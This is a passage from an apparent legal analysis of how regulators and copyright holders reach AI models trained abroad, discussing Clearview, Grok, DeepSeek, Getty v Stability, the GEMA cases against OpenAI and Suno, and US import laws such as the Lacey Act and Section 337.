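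The investors withdrew the petition on 9 March 2026, explaining that the US Trade Representative intended to open a broader investigation, which could make a petition about one company redundant (Financial News, 2026). They had not objected to model deletion, and the company that had to delete its model was not American. But the petition shows the political pressure a regulator may face if it orders an American developer to destroy a valuable model. South Korea exports a great deal to the United States, so the threat of tariffs gives the US government leverage.

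### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

European regulators had much less leverage over Clearview AI, which has no office in the EU. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data on people in their countries. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. There is no public record that Clearview paid any of these fines or proved that it had deleted the data.

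France's regulator gave Clearview two months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. In May 2023 it demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. The new demand changed little, since Clearview had already ignored the first fine.

Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it and has called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It has also argued that it can't comply with a national deletion order, because a photograph from the web doesn't show whether the person lives in France. The difficulty is real, but Clearview created it by collecting pictures indiscriminately. The company could delete the pictures of people who identify themselves to it, but most people don't know they are in the database.

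In Britain, Clearview is still disputing jurisdiction more than four years after the fine. A lower tribunal cancelled the penalty in October 2023, reasoning that Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the remaining issues back to the lower tribunal, and Clearview took the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal. Australia's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview to delete Australians' images in 2021, but decided in August 2024 not to pursue the matter further.

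These orders covered the photographs and the biometric data Clearview had computed from them, but not the software it had trained to compare faces. Even full compliance would therefore have left the company with a working face recognition model.

The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A criminal case could be more effective than another fine, because the managers would risk arrest if they traveled to Europe.

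Clearview did change its conduct after the American Civil Liberties Union sued it in an Illinois court. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States. An Illinois judge could punish it for breaking that agreement. The French regulator imposed a larger fine and a broader order, but it had no comparable power over a company in America.

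### Why one country's courts rarely collect another's fines

A regulator that can't find a company's money in the regulator's own country might ask a court in the company's home country to collect the fine. In most common law countries, including the United States and Britain, the court will normally refuse. The US Supreme Court held in *The Antelope* (1825) that courts do not enforce another country's penal laws. Courts have since applied similar reasoning to foreign taxes and other claims by which a government exercises its public powers.

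The main reason is sovereignty. If an American court seized Clearview's bank account on behalf of the Dutch government, it would be using American state power to carry out Dutch policy. The judge might also have to decide whether that policy was acceptable, which could embarrass both governments. Countries can agree by treaty to collect each other's penalties, and some do so for taxes, but the United States and the EU have no such treaty for data protection fines.

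American states often enforce foreign judgments that award money to a private person. Most have adopted model legislation for such judgments, but it excludes fines and other penalties. If a Dutch court ordered Clearview to compensate a Dutch woman, an American judge could therefore consider enforcing the judgment. The judge would still ask whether the Dutch court had a proper basis for jurisdiction over a company that had never set up business in the Netherlands.

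An order to delete a model is even harder to enforce abroad, because it doesn't award a sum of money and someone would have to supervise the company, examine its servers and punish it if it kept a copy. A foreign judge has little reason to do this for a regulator whose decision may conflict with the law where the company operates.

A fine from A will therefore have no practical effect on the company in B unless the company has money in A, moves some there, or faces a regulator in B that finds a violation of B's own law.

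### X's promise about the posts that trained Grok

The Irish regulator didn't have this problem with X, because the social network has its European headquarters in Dublin. In 2024, X was using public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, unless users switched off a setting. In August the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop this, using an emergency power for the first time.

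X agreed within days to suspend its use of personal data from the public posts of people in the EU and European Economic Area. The commitment covered posts that X had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August 2024. On 4 September X made the commitment permanent, and the court case ended.

The undertaking, as the DPC announced it, covered only the data. X did not promise to delete Grok, retrain it or remove whatever the posts had contributed to its weights, so it could keep the benefit of any training run it had already completed with them. The DPC recognised that the wider question remained open and asked the EDPB for the opinion on unlawfully trained models. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

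The result came quickly compared with the years that European regulators have spent on Clearview. X had staff and money in Dublin, and a judge there could have punished it for breaking its promise. But the DPC accepted the remedy that burdened X least, which stopped one use of the posts without testing whether an Irish court would order a company to destroy a major model.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

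The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no European headquarters when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

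South Korea got more cooperation. According to a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores in February 2025 after investigators found that it was sending data to servers of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In April the PIPC, the country's privacy regulator, told DeepSeek to stop unlawful transfers, delete the data it had exported, publish a privacy policy in Korean and appoint a local representative. The app returned to the stores later that month.

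The PIPC had leverage because DeepSeek wanted its app back in the stores, and changing a privacy policy was a small concession for access to Korean users. The data deletion is harder to check, for the same reason as in the Alipay case.

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to either meet the EU's conditions for sending personal data to China or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, so in June the commissioner notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires large platforms to review such notices and decide what to do.

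A notice of this kind is weaker than an order. Apple and Google could disagree with the commissioner's legal view, though they risked losing their protection from liability if they kept offering an app they knew to be unlawful. Neither company appears to have removed the app because of the notices. Contacting them was still useful to the commissioner because both have large European businesses and respond to regulators.

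All three authorities were concerned with how the app handled its users' data, not with how DeepSeek had collected its training data. Acting against the app would have given them little control over the model, because DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models.

### Which levers worked

The four cases differ mainly in what the company stood to lose in the regulator's country.

| Company | What it stood to lose locally | What regulators obtained | What happened to the model |
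|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay | Its partnership with Kakao Pay and its work for Apple in South Korea | Fines on Kakao Pay and Apple | The PIPC ordered its destruction, but nobody has publicly confirmed it |
| Clearview AI | Very little in Europe | Fines with no public record of payment | Clearview kept it |
| X | Its European headquarters in Dublin | A permanent promise not to use certain posts for training | X kept it |
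| DeepSeek | Its place in the app stores | New commitments in South Korea, but refusal in Italy | DeepSeek kept it, and had already published the weights |

Local assets made the most immediate difference to whether a company complied. X had assets in Ireland and had to take an Irish judge seriously, while Clearview had none in France and could leave a French penalty unpaid. But assets only make an order enforceable, and the DPC did not ask for an order that covered the model's weights. A regulator that wants a model destroyed still needs a legal basis and must persuade a court that a milder remedy isn't enough.

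A regulator can use a local partner to influence a foreign company that has no assets in the country. This works best if the foreign company depends on the partner for data or customers, as Alipay did. The drawback is that the regulator punishes the partner for a violation that the foreign company may have profited from more. Kakao Pay had sent the data, so the PIPC had good reason to fine it. The shops in C would have a stronger complaint than Kakao Pay if a regulator used them to put pressure on the company in B.

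Removing an app from app stores can quickly make it harder for new users to find. It does little against a company that sells to businesses through its own website, and it doesn't affect installed copies. A regulator could also ask a site that hosts model files to remove a company's downloadable weights, as Berlin asked Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app, but copies would remain elsewhere.

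The regulator in A is in much the same position as the French authority was with Clearview. The company in B copied the photographs without a partner's help and sells nothing in A. The regulator's best option is probably to publish a detailed decision and send it to the regulator in C, which has authority over the shops.

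## Does copyright law reach a model trained in another country?

The photographers whose pictures the company in B copied can sue without waiting for a regulator. But copyright is territorial, so copying done in B normally infringes only B's copyright. The photographers could argue that the model is itself an illegal copy, so anyone who brings it into C breaks C's law. Or they could ask a court in C to judge the copying in B. Courts in London and Munich have ruled on these arguments since November 2025, with very different results.

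### The British rule on imported copies

British copyright law covers some articles made abroad. According to Chambers, a legal directory, section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 prohibits importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Section 23 covers possessing or dealing in one. Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

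A printer can lawfully produce a novel in a country where its copyright has expired, but a bookseller breaks the law by knowingly importing those copies into Britain while the copyright is still in force there.

After dropping its claim over training, Getty argued in the High Court that Stable Diffusion's weights were infringing copies. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), both sides accepted that the model had learned from Getty's pictures and that this had involved storing copies of them. Getty's case was that storing them would have been an infringement if it had been done in Britain.

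If Getty is right, it hardly matters where a developer trains a model. British law has no general exception for commercial AI training, so even a model trained lawfully in Japan could become an infringing copy when a customer downloaded it in London.

Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object and that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work.

### Why Getty lost in the High Court

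In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice ruled on 4 November 2025 that an article can be intangible, as Stability had disputed, so a downloaded file of weights can qualify. But she agreed with Stability that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her conclusion that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

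In an earlier English case, *Sony v Ball* (2004), the court treated a games console's memory chip as an infringing copy while the chip held part of a game. Stable Diffusion's weights never held any of Getty's pictures, even briefly. Sidley (2025) summarises the Getty ruling as holding that using infringing copies to create something else does not make the new thing an infringing copy.

An analogy supports the judge. If an engineer designs a bicycle with the help of a pirated manual, someone has copied the manual unlawfully, but few people would call the bicycle a copy of it. Getty could answer that training is different, because every picture changes the weights and the model would be useless without pictures. That shows how much the developer gained from the copying, which is a good reason to make it pay, but it doesn't show that the weights are a "copy", the word used in the statute.

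The ruling leaves a gap that Parliament closed for books. A developer can train a model abroad and then sell it in Britain, even though it might not have been allowed to make the model there.

The judge also distinguished downloading a model from using one on a foreign server. Someone in Britain who only sends requests to the server does not import or possess the model. If C were Britain, the photographers could use the import rule only against the downloaded file, and they would have to show that it contained their pictures. The rule would not cover the company's website even if Getty's reading of the statute were correct.

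### Getty's appeal

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it wrote that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software generally, according to *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026 and appears not to have ruled by early December.

Mills & Reeve, another law firm, divides the appeal into two questions, one of which is whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy. Getty says it doesn't, and the wording of section 27(3) gives it some support, because the test there concerns how the article was made and does not mention its contents. Stability can rely on the ordinary meaning of "copy".

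The other question is whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's pictures. The answer matters less for other developers because it depends on evidence about one model. A win for Getty on the meaning of "infringing copy" could affect almost every downloadable model trained on protected works without permission.

Even then, an importer would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy. The shops in C may know nothing about the photographs when they download the file. A detailed letter from the photographers would make it much harder for them to claim afterwards that they did not know.

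The appeal won't decide whether a developer may train on protected works inside Britain, because Getty dropped that claim. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* made this point just before the hearing.

### Song lyrics inside OpenAI's weights

A week after the Getty ruling, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, that the weights therefore contained copies, and that OpenAI was responsible for those copies. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics almost unchanged. The case was brought by GEMA, which manages the rights of more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

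The same group of judges explained their reasoning at greater length in July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno* (LG München I, 2026). Under EU law, a copy doesn't have to be something a person can read or hear directly. A memory card can hold a copy of a song, for example, even though nobody can hear it without a device. The judges applied this rule to weights because the model can turn them back into music.

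Suno, an American company that generates music with AI, objected that no "parameter player" exists to play a model's weights. The judges answered that the music generator plays them. Suno also relied on a decision in which the EU's Court of Justice refused copyright protection for the taste of a cheese because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively. The judges replied that Suno's case concerned songs, which people can identify.

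The British and German rulings conflict less than they appear to. Mrs Justice Smith found on the evidence that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures, while the Munich judges found that OpenAI's models had stored the lyrics. British law, like German law, treats electronic storage of a work as copying. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs on request, the judge might have found infringing copies without changing her reading of the statute.

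The English and Munich courts describe model weights differently. Mrs Justice Smith distinguished learned patterns from stored works, while the Munich judges treated a pattern detailed enough to reproduce a song as a copy of that song.

On either view, memorisation gives a claim only to the owners of the memorised works. If a model contained nine songs and only general patterns from a million others, the owners of the million would have no claim over the weights. The photographers in A also couldn't prompt the company's face recognition model to produce a picture, because it returns a judgment about whether two faces match. To recover one, they would need access to the weights and a specialised extraction method.

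### American rules on importing and destroying copies

The United States has a similar import rule. Under 17 U.S.C. 602, importing copies without the owner's permission is infringement if making them was infringement, or would have been if American copyright law had applied. A judge would therefore apply American law to training abroad as if it had happened in the United States.

The American rule has a limit that British law lacks, because the American law it hypothetically applies to foreign training includes fair use. If training on lawfully acquired books is fair use, as the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held, a model trained the same way in another country should also pass the test.

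The statute also defines copies as material objects in which someone has fixed a work, so a plaintiff still faces Getty's problem of showing that the weights contain the work. The Munich view has some American support. In *Suno*, the judges quote a passage, which they attribute to the US Copyright Office, reasoning that weights are fixed because they don't change without further training, and that a machine can reproduce memorised works from them. The judges did not have to decide whether this reasoning is correct.

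An American judge's power to order destruction under 17 U.S.C. 503 could matter more. It covers infringing copies and the "articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced". Congress had printing plates, moulds and master tapes in mind. But if a model produces infringing pictures for users in the United States, a plaintiff could argue that the model is such an article, even if its weights contain no copy. The place of training wouldn't matter, because the infringement would be the pictures the model produced in America.

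The judge would still have to weigh the objections to deleting a whole model over a few works. If the weights were on a server abroad, the court could enforce a deletion order only if the company had assets or business to lose in the United States.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

In its lawsuit against Suno, unlike in the other *GEMA* case, GEMA also asked the German judges to rule on the training itself, which had taken place in the United States.

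Suno trained its models on millions of complete recordings. It extracted the disputed songs from YouTube by stream ripping, which turns a streamed recording into a downloaded file. To do this, it bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", which hides each file's real address and keeps changing how it does so. Suno then cut the recordings into fragments and converted them into numbers for training.

GEMA sued over five whole songs, including "Forever Young", and the chorus of a sixth, "Mambo No. 5". The claim covered the music but not the lyrics. GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a broad style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. For each song, they entered the same prompt repeatedly and chose the output that showed the infringement most clearly.

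| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

Suno argued that the lyrics had largely determined the result, because the number and stress of the syllables shape a melody. It added that its model was too small to hold even 1% of the training data, and asked why the model would have kept these six songs out of millions.

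The size argument shows that the model can't have stored everything, but GEMA didn't need to prove that it had. A model could still have stored a few very famous songs. The argument about lyrics is better, since words do limit the rhythm, but they don't explain why the output for "Atemlos" had nearly the same chorus melody as the original, in the same key and at the same tempo. The judges listened to the songs and compared the scores. They decided without a court-appointed expert, reasoning that they were average listeners themselves.

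They also rejected the idea that GEMA had steered the model by trying 176 times. Repeating an unchanged prompt gives the model no new information, so each attempt draws from the same range of possible results. In October 2024 Suno had 2.21 million visitors. If one in a thousand had entered the lyrics of "Atemlos" once, and one attempt in 176 had succeeded, Suno would have produced about 13 close copies that month.

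Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar who writes the blog TechnoLlama, is more suspicious of this kind of evidence. He doubts that many people would use Suno to hear "Rasputin" when they could play it on YouTube, and thinks courts should look at how the public uses a model. The judges did have some evidence of public use, including online tutorials on making cover versions with Suno. Guadamuz suspects that users make many of these covers by uploading the original recording, which wouldn't show that the model had memorised it. Ordinary use matters to how much harm a model does, but an unusual prompt can prove just as well that the weights contain a song.

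### Copies on servers in Germany

The British ruling gave developers a reason to keep their weights on foreign servers. Suno hosted its website in the United States, but it kept the model for German users on nearby servers in Germany so that they could start listening while the software was still generating a song. The judges concluded that Suno had stored copies of the six songs in Germany.

After the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer kept any weights in Germany. The judges disregarded this statement because it came too late, and said it would not have helped Suno anyway. Under German law, a company that has infringed once normally has to promise not to do so again and accept a penalty if it breaks the promise, which Suno had not done.

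The EU's exception for text and data mining did not protect Suno. The judges accepted that it can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling a training set. But in their view it does not cover a song that stays in the weights, because that copy serves no further analysis. The judges added that if developers cannot technically prevent memorisation, the exception does not permit them to train on protected works at all. This is much stricter than the usual reading, which lets developers use works whose owners haven't opted out.

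Suno also lacked the lawful access that the exception requires, because it had circumvented the rolling cipher. The judges held that the AI Act's separate copyright duties do not replace the owner's permission, so Suno could not rely on them either.

### How a German court came to judge American training

The court could easily establish jurisdiction over what happened in Germany because Suno offered its service there. For jurisdiction over the training, it relied on section 131 of the German law on collecting societies, which lets a collecting society with claims against the same infringer in several court districts bring them all in one district.

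Lawmakers proposed this rule in 1962 so that the society would not have to sue separately in every town where a travelling promoter played music without a licence. Suno argued that a rule for dividing cases among German courts could not give those courts authority over acts in America. The judges answered that German rules on local jurisdiction normally determine international jurisdiction too, and that nothing in the rule's text requires every infringement to have happened in Germany.

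They also had to reconcile this with international law. They said a state's power to enforce judgments is strictly limited to its own territory, but its powers to make rules and decide cases are not. A state may decide a case about foreign conduct if it has a genuine connection with it. Here GEMA was based in Germany, most of the songwriters were German, and the training was closely linked to the infringements in Germany.

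Only collecting societies can use this route, so an individual photographer could not. A German society that manages rights in pictures might be able to, but it would need at least one plausible claim that the same company infringed in Germany. The Munich judges said they would have had no jurisdiction if every infringement had taken place abroad.

A more ordinary route is for the copyright owner to sue in the developer's home courts. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that English courts can hear a claim under American copyright law against a defendant in England. Stability is a British company, so Getty could in principle have asked an English judge to apply the law of the country where the training took place. Getty is suing Stability in the United States instead.

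### Fair use, as decided in Munich

Under EU rules, a court applies the copyright law of the country for which the owner claims protection, so the judges applied American law to copying in the United States. They refused Suno's request for an expert on American law and did the research themselves, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.

Suno relied on *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which American judges had found the training of language models highly transformative, meaning that it gave the works a new purpose. The Munich judges went through the four factors of fair use and decided every one against Suno, as SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains:

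- **Purpose of the use.** Suno's model produced recordings that closely resembled the originals, so the judges did not accept that its use was transformative. They also counted the circumvention of the rolling cipher as evidence of bad faith.
- **Nature of the works.** The outputs drew on the creative parts of the songs, which copyright protects most strongly.
- **Amount used.** Suno copied whole songs, and its outputs made them accessible to the public. American courts have been more lenient when a company makes internal copies that nobody outside ever sees.
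- **Effect on the market.** The outputs could replace the originals, and Suno had not shown that they did no harm.

The main step was to judge the training by what the model later produced. The *Bartz* judge had left this possibility open, noting that the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. Still, an American judge might judge the training and the outputs separately, allowing the training but making Suno pay for the outputs.

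The argument about the cipher is also open to challenge. American law forbids circumventing measures that control access to a work, but not circumventing measures that only prevent copying. Suno said the cipher only prevented copying, because anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube, and an American court could well agree.

American law was still developing when the Munich court ruled. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that a US appeals court ruled against Ross, a defunct legal research startup, in the Thomson Reuters case but stressed that the case was not about generative AI. The music industry is also suing Suno in the United States, where a court may reach a different conclusion about the same company's training.

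### What the court ordered and refused

The judgment of 31 July 2026 separates four kinds of conduct.

| What Suno did | Where | Law applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the songs to train its models | United States | American | Forbidden |
| Stored the songs in the weights | Germany | German | Forbidden |
| Offered the model and the music generator | Germany | German | Forbidden as communication to the public, but not as "making available" |
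| Generated recognisable versions of the songs | Germany | German | Forbidden as copying and as communication to the public, but not as "making available" |

The court held that Suno communicated the songs to the public by offering the model, because this gave people the possibility of access. GEMA had relied first on a more specific right, to make a work available "at a time of the user's choosing". The judges refused that claim because a user who may need 176 attempts can't simply call up the song, but they upheld GEMA's alternative claim under the broader right of communication to the public. The judgment therefore contradicts TechnoLlama's report that the court rejected GEMA's claim that merely offering the model communicated the songs to the public.

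That part of the ruling could matter a great deal for hosted access. In Britain, using a model on a foreign server is not importation. The Munich court held that Suno infringed by offering access to a model that contained the songs, whether or not anyone retrieved them. The judges mentioned the copies on German servers in reaching this conclusion, so a developer that kept all its weights abroad could try to argue that its case is different. But their general definition of communication does not depend on where the server is.

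Each breach of an order can cost Suno up to €250,000 or lead to up to six months' detention, which in practice would apply to its managers. GEMA can enforce the four bans while the case continues if it first puts up €150,000 as security for each. Suno must also disclose the extent of its use and its revenue, and pay damages the court has yet to calculate. The disclosure and damages cover only four of the songs, because one of the three composers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" had not signed an agreement with GEMA. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the orders in a national newspaper at Suno's expense.

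The court did not order Suno to destroy its models. The ban on storing the songs in weights applies to Germany, so Suno can keep the existing models on American servers and serve American customers. The ban on copying in the United States would affect Suno if it wanted to train a new model on the same six recordings.

The judgment was not final as of 13 August 2026, according to SKW Schwarz. The judges refused to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice because they thought its earlier decisions had settled the points of EU law. A higher German court could take a different view.

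### Would an American court enforce the order?

Guadamuz, writing on TechnoLlama, accepts that German courts can deal with infringing outputs in Germany, but he objects to an order requiring an American company to stop doing something in America that may be legal there. He can't see an American court enforcing that order and does not expect this part of the ruling to survive an appeal.

He is probably right about enforcement, and the Munich judges' reasoning supports his view. They claimed jurisdiction over the case but acknowledged that a state can enforce a judgment abroad only with the other state's consent. An American court would probably treat a German fine for disobeying the judgment like the French fine on Clearview, and the ban on training would be no easier to enforce there.

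The damages have a better chance of being enforced in America, because they would go to GEMA, a private organisation. An American judge would probably accept that the Munich court had jurisdiction over outputs in Germany. To collect damages over training in America, however, GEMA would have to defend a rule that lawmakers wrote for travelling promoters, and Suno could argue that American courts should decide what American law allows.

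The order can still affect Suno without being enforced in America. If Suno wants German subscribers, it has to obey the orders that concern Germany or risk repeated fines, and GEMA could try to seize money that German customers or business partners owe Suno. Suno could also buy a licence, as the judges pointed out, or leave the German market.

### Suing where the users are

Other claimants have avoided the Munich court's most controversial step by concentrating on a developer's business or its model's outputs in their own country.

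In November 2025 an Ontario judge allowed several Canadian news publishers, including the *Toronto Star*, to continue a lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI argued that it had trained its models outside Canada and that the dispute belonged in the United States. The judge held that the court could hear the case because OpenAI did business in Ontario. The ruling did not decide whether Canadian copyright law applies to copying on foreign computers. The publishers will still have to prove at trial that it does, but they can do so in Ontario and with access to OpenAI's documents.

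In a similar dispute in India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. The court's questions included whether it had jurisdiction, since OpenAI's servers were abroad. Guadamuz, on TechnoLlama, discusses a 2026 Delhi decision alongside *Suno* because both raise the question of jurisdiction. He also notes that the claimants in both cases relied on outputs obtained with carefully chosen prompts.

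American companies use the same approach against Chinese developers. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company, in a federal court in California. They alleged that its video generator, Hailuo AI, let users create videos of characters such as Darth Vader. The studios don't need to prove where MiniMax trained the model if they can show that the company delivered infringing videos to Americans. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed. A judgment would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets, but it could endanger MiniMax's business with American customers, app stores and payment companies.

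In a case before the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, complained that Google's chatbot Gemini had given users a summary too close to one of its articles. An Advocate General, who advises the court before it decides, suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini's infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. If it follows this one, a publisher in any EU country could act against infringing answers that reach users there, wherever the developer trained the model.

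A copyright claim over outputs suits models that produce text, music or pictures. The model from the company in B tells the shops whether two faces match, which copies nobody's photograph. Unless the photographers could prove that the model's weights contained their pictures, they would probably have to sue in B, where the training may have been legal.

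## Can a model be stopped at the border like illegal goods?

Customs officers can sometimes seize a product because of how it was obtained, regardless of what it contains. American officers can seize a plank from an illegally felled rosewood tree, for example, even if it is identical to a legal one. The United States has laws of this kind for wildlife, timber and goods made with forced labour. None of them mentions AI models, but they show how a country can act on wrongdoing abroad, and who has to prove it.

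### Wildlife and timber taken in breach of foreign law

The Lacey Act, which dates from 1900, makes it illegal to import, sell or buy wildlife that someone took, transported or sold in violation of foreign law. Congress extended it to timber and other plants in 2008. Only foreign laws that regulate wildlife or plants count, so Americans can still buy fish from a company that cheats on its income tax at home.

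American judges therefore have to decide what the foreign law required. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld convictions over lobster tails from Honduras. Three of the defendants had received prison sentences of about eight years. Some of the tails were smaller than Honduran rules allowed, and the exporters had packed them in plastic bags instead of boxes. After the trial, Honduran authorities said the rules had been invalid. The American judges relied on what Honduran officials had said earlier, because they thought a conviction could not depend on a foreign government's later change of mind.

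The government has to prove the foreign violation. The penalty is then heaviest for people who knew the goods were illegal, and lighter for people who would have known if they had taken reasonable care. The government can take the goods whatever the importer knew. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that an importer could not keep 144,774 pounds of Russian crab by showing that it did not know the catch was illegal.

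Timber importers must declare the species, country of harvest, quantity and value. Harvest permits and records that trace the wood to a particular forest are good evidence of care, but no certificate guarantees that officers will release a shipment. Gibson Guitar agreed in 2012 to pay a $300,000 penalty over ebony from Madagascar. One of its employees had travelled there and told the company that the law banned harvesting ebony and exporting it unfinished.

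If the United States were country C and Congress passed a version of the Lacey Act for training data, prosecutors would have to prove that the company in B broke A's law when it copied the photographs. The chain of shops would escape punishment if it had made reasonable enquiries, but it could still lose its copy of the model. The Lacey Act's definition of wildlife includes "offspring", and a similar definition in the new law could cover a second model trained on the first one's outputs.

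Congress would also have to choose which foreign laws count. A shipment of lobster usually comes from one country, but a language model's training text comes from almost all of them. Some of those countries forbid people to copy criticism of the government, and American judges would be unlikely to want to enforce those bans.

### Forced labour, where the importer has to prove innocence

Since 1930 the United States has banned imports made "wholly or in part" by forced labour. For decades officers had to find evidence against particular goods, which is difficult when the factory is in a country that won't let them in. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, reverses the burden of proof for goods from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where governments and researchers have documented forced labour among Uyghurs and other minorities. Customs officers now presume that forced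 labour was used in anything made there, even partly, and in goods from companies on a government list, wherever those companies operate.

To overcome the presumption, an importer must follow the government's guidance on checking suppliers, answer all of the officers' questions and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that forced labour played no part. That standard is higher than the ordinary one in civil cases. The customs agency must report every exception to Congress.

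Importers usually prefer to show that the presumption doesn't apply because nothing in the product came from Xinjiang or a listed company. For a cotton shirt, they need purchase orders, invoices, proof of payment, and production and shipping records for every step from the field to the finished shirt. Officers can compare these records with laboratory tests that indicate where the cotton grew. The law sets no minimum share, so a small amount of Xinjiang cotton is enough to stop the shirt, much as a small amount of bad data is enough under the FTC's orders.

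This law also lets American officers stop the shirt even if nobody broke a Chinese rule. A country that copied the approach for AI could set its own standard for how developers must collect photographs and apply it to models from anywhere, regardless of A's law.

Whether the company's model could be stopped would probably depend on who has the burden of proof. Under a Lacey-style law, prosecutors have to prove what the company took, so it benefits from having deleted its photographs. Under a presumption of illegality, the company would lose because of the deletion, since it can no longer show where its training data came from. But a presumption would also block models from honest developers who kept poor records, and many of today's models might not meet the standard.

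### Stolen secrets and Chinese railway wheels

Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 is more promising for tainted models because it isn't limited to one type of goods or one region. It prohibits unfair competition and "unfair acts in the importation of articles". The International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency, investigates companies' complaints, most of which accuse importers of infringing patents or other intellectual property. If it finds a violation, it can issue an *exclusion order*, which bars articles from entering the country. The process is fast for litigation. According to *AI and Section 337 Investigations* (Fues and Garg, 2026), the ITC typically holds a hearing within nine months and finishes its review within sixteen.

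The most useful precedent is *TianRui v. ITC* (2011). Amsted, an American manufacturer, owned a secret process for casting steel railway wheels and licensed it to foundries in China. TianRui, a Chinese company, tried and failed to get a licence, then hired nine employees away from one of the foundries. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) found that TianRui had misused 128 trade secrets. Some of TianRui's technical documents had the same typing errors as the foundry's. The ITC excluded TianRui's wheels from the United States.

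TianRui argued that American law did not apply because the employees had disclosed the secrets in China. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. In their view, the ITC was only setting conditions for entry into the United States, not policing business in China, where TianRui remained free to sell its wheels. If foreign conduct didn't count, a company could steal secrets abroad and import goods made with them. Judge Moore dissented, mainly because the conduct had taken place entirely in China (Field, *TianRui*).

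The same reasoning could apply to a model trained abroad, but the judges in *TianRui* applied an American standard for trade secrets rather than enforcing Chinese law, and found no conflict with China's standard. A complaint like Amsted's must also show that the imports threaten to destroy or substantially injure an American industry. Amsted no longer used the stolen process in the United States, but it met this condition because TianRui's wheels competed with wheels Amsted made there by another method.

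The people in A couldn't meet that condition, because none of them runs an American business that competes with the company. An American rival that paid for licensed photographs might meet it. Its case would be strongest if the company had used the rival's confidential data. If an employee of the rival took its private collection of labelled faces to B, and the company trained a model on it and shipped cameras containing the model, the case would be very close to *TianRui*, except that the confidential material would be a dataset rather than a casting process.

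Photographs that anyone could see on social media are not trade secrets, so the rival would instead have to persuade the ITC that unlawful copying is an unfair act in itself. Section 337 is worded broadly enough to allow this argument, but the argument would be new.

### Why a download is not an article

The ITC also needs an article to exclude. ClearCorrect, which made plastic teeth aligners, scanned models of its patients' teeth in the United States and sent the data to Pakistan. Staff there designed a series of digital models showing the teeth moving step by step into position, then sent the files back to the United States, where the company 3D-printed the models and moulded the aligners. A competitor, Align Technology, complained that this infringed its patents, and the ITC decided that the transmitted files were articles it could bar.

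The Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015). The majority held that "articles" means "material things". Dictionaries from the 1920s, when Congress chose the word, mostly defined it that way. Congress had also let officers seize articles and turn them away at ports, which they can't do with a transmission. Judge Newman objected that the majority had failed to adapt the law to new technology.

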